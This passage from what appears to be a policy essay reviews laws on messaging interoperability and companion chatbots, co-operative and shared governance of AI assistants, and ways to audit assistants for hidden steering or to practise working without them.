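Interoperability makes a service easier to leave because people can switch without losing contact with those who stay. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to exchange messages with rivals that ask for it. The requirement first covered messages between two people, expanded to group chats in 2025, and will cover calls from 2027. In November 2025, Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to chat with people on two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. But larger rivals can decline to connect, and Signal and Threema have said connecting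 would weaken their users' privacy.

The act normally covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it wouldn't apply to the association's operator, which has four million. The act's duty to exchange messages also doesn't apply to social networks or to the memory an assistant has built up.

Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 and set to take effect on 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let users take their data, including their connections to others, to a rival service and to keep the services connected through an open protocol. The prospect of losing their audience kept many academics on Twitter, and the law could help people leave a platform without that loss. But it protects only Utah residents, whose friends may live elsewhere. A record of someone's connections also contains information about other people, who didn't ask for it to be moved.

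Neither law would bring back a familiar companion, and easier switching would do little about a fault that several models share.

### Laws on companion chatbots

US lawmakers have recently paid more attention to AI companions than to main channels of social contact. State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

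New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours during continued use. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and disclosure. It adds protections for children, such as reminders to take a break, and lets people sue if a violation harms them. From July 2027, it will also require operators to report each year on how they handle users in crisis.

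These rules address some of the most serious harm to individuals, but they are less likely to reduce dependence, because most attached users already know they are talking to software. Reminders may not do much about persuasion either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have restricted reward techniques that encourage excessive use, but lawmakers removed that provision. Neither state's law gives users a right to notice before a companion changes, while China's rules at least require notice when a service ends.

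### User-owned intermediaries and shared governance

User ownership gives members control over decisions the operator would otherwise make. Social.coop, a Mastodon server, is owned by its members, who pay what they can afford and vote on its rules. Running an assistant costs much more than running a small server, so a co-operative would probably rent its model from a large company. Its members could decide whom the assistant introduces and what it remembers, but the model's faults would still affect them and everyone else who rented it.

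A company can also give users some control without ownership, though large votes have tended to work poorly. In 2012, Facebook asked its users to vote on changes that included ending such votes. The result would bind the company only if 30% of its roughly one billion users took part. About 670,000 did, less than 0.1%, and Facebook made the changes even though most of those who voted opposed them.

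A smaller group that has time to study the question may do better. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. The participants could not require the company to release that model. A group could check an operator's discretion only if it saw proposed changes before they took effect, could block some of them, and had members chosen by someone other than the operator.

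### Detecting steering and practising without the system

Even a group with the power to block changes would need experts to look for hidden steering. Auditors could send an assistant the same request from thousands of test accounts that differed only in politics or neighbourhood, and compare the people it introduced to each account. They would also need a record of changes to the model and its instructions, because an operator might behave well during a test. Most governments don't require checks like these for persuasion. An OECD assessment of 23 countries, cited by the UN panel, found that most existing frameworks did not yet account for research on how persuasion works.

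Groups can protect their own ability to organise without waiting for a law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", which organisations can use to check whether people rely too much on AI systems. The association could do this simply by holding one meeting a year without its assistant. Someone would have to print the list, ring the members who don't answer their door and take the minutes by hand. The meeting would show what members no longer know, such as how to reach the plumber, while they could still get that information from the assistant.
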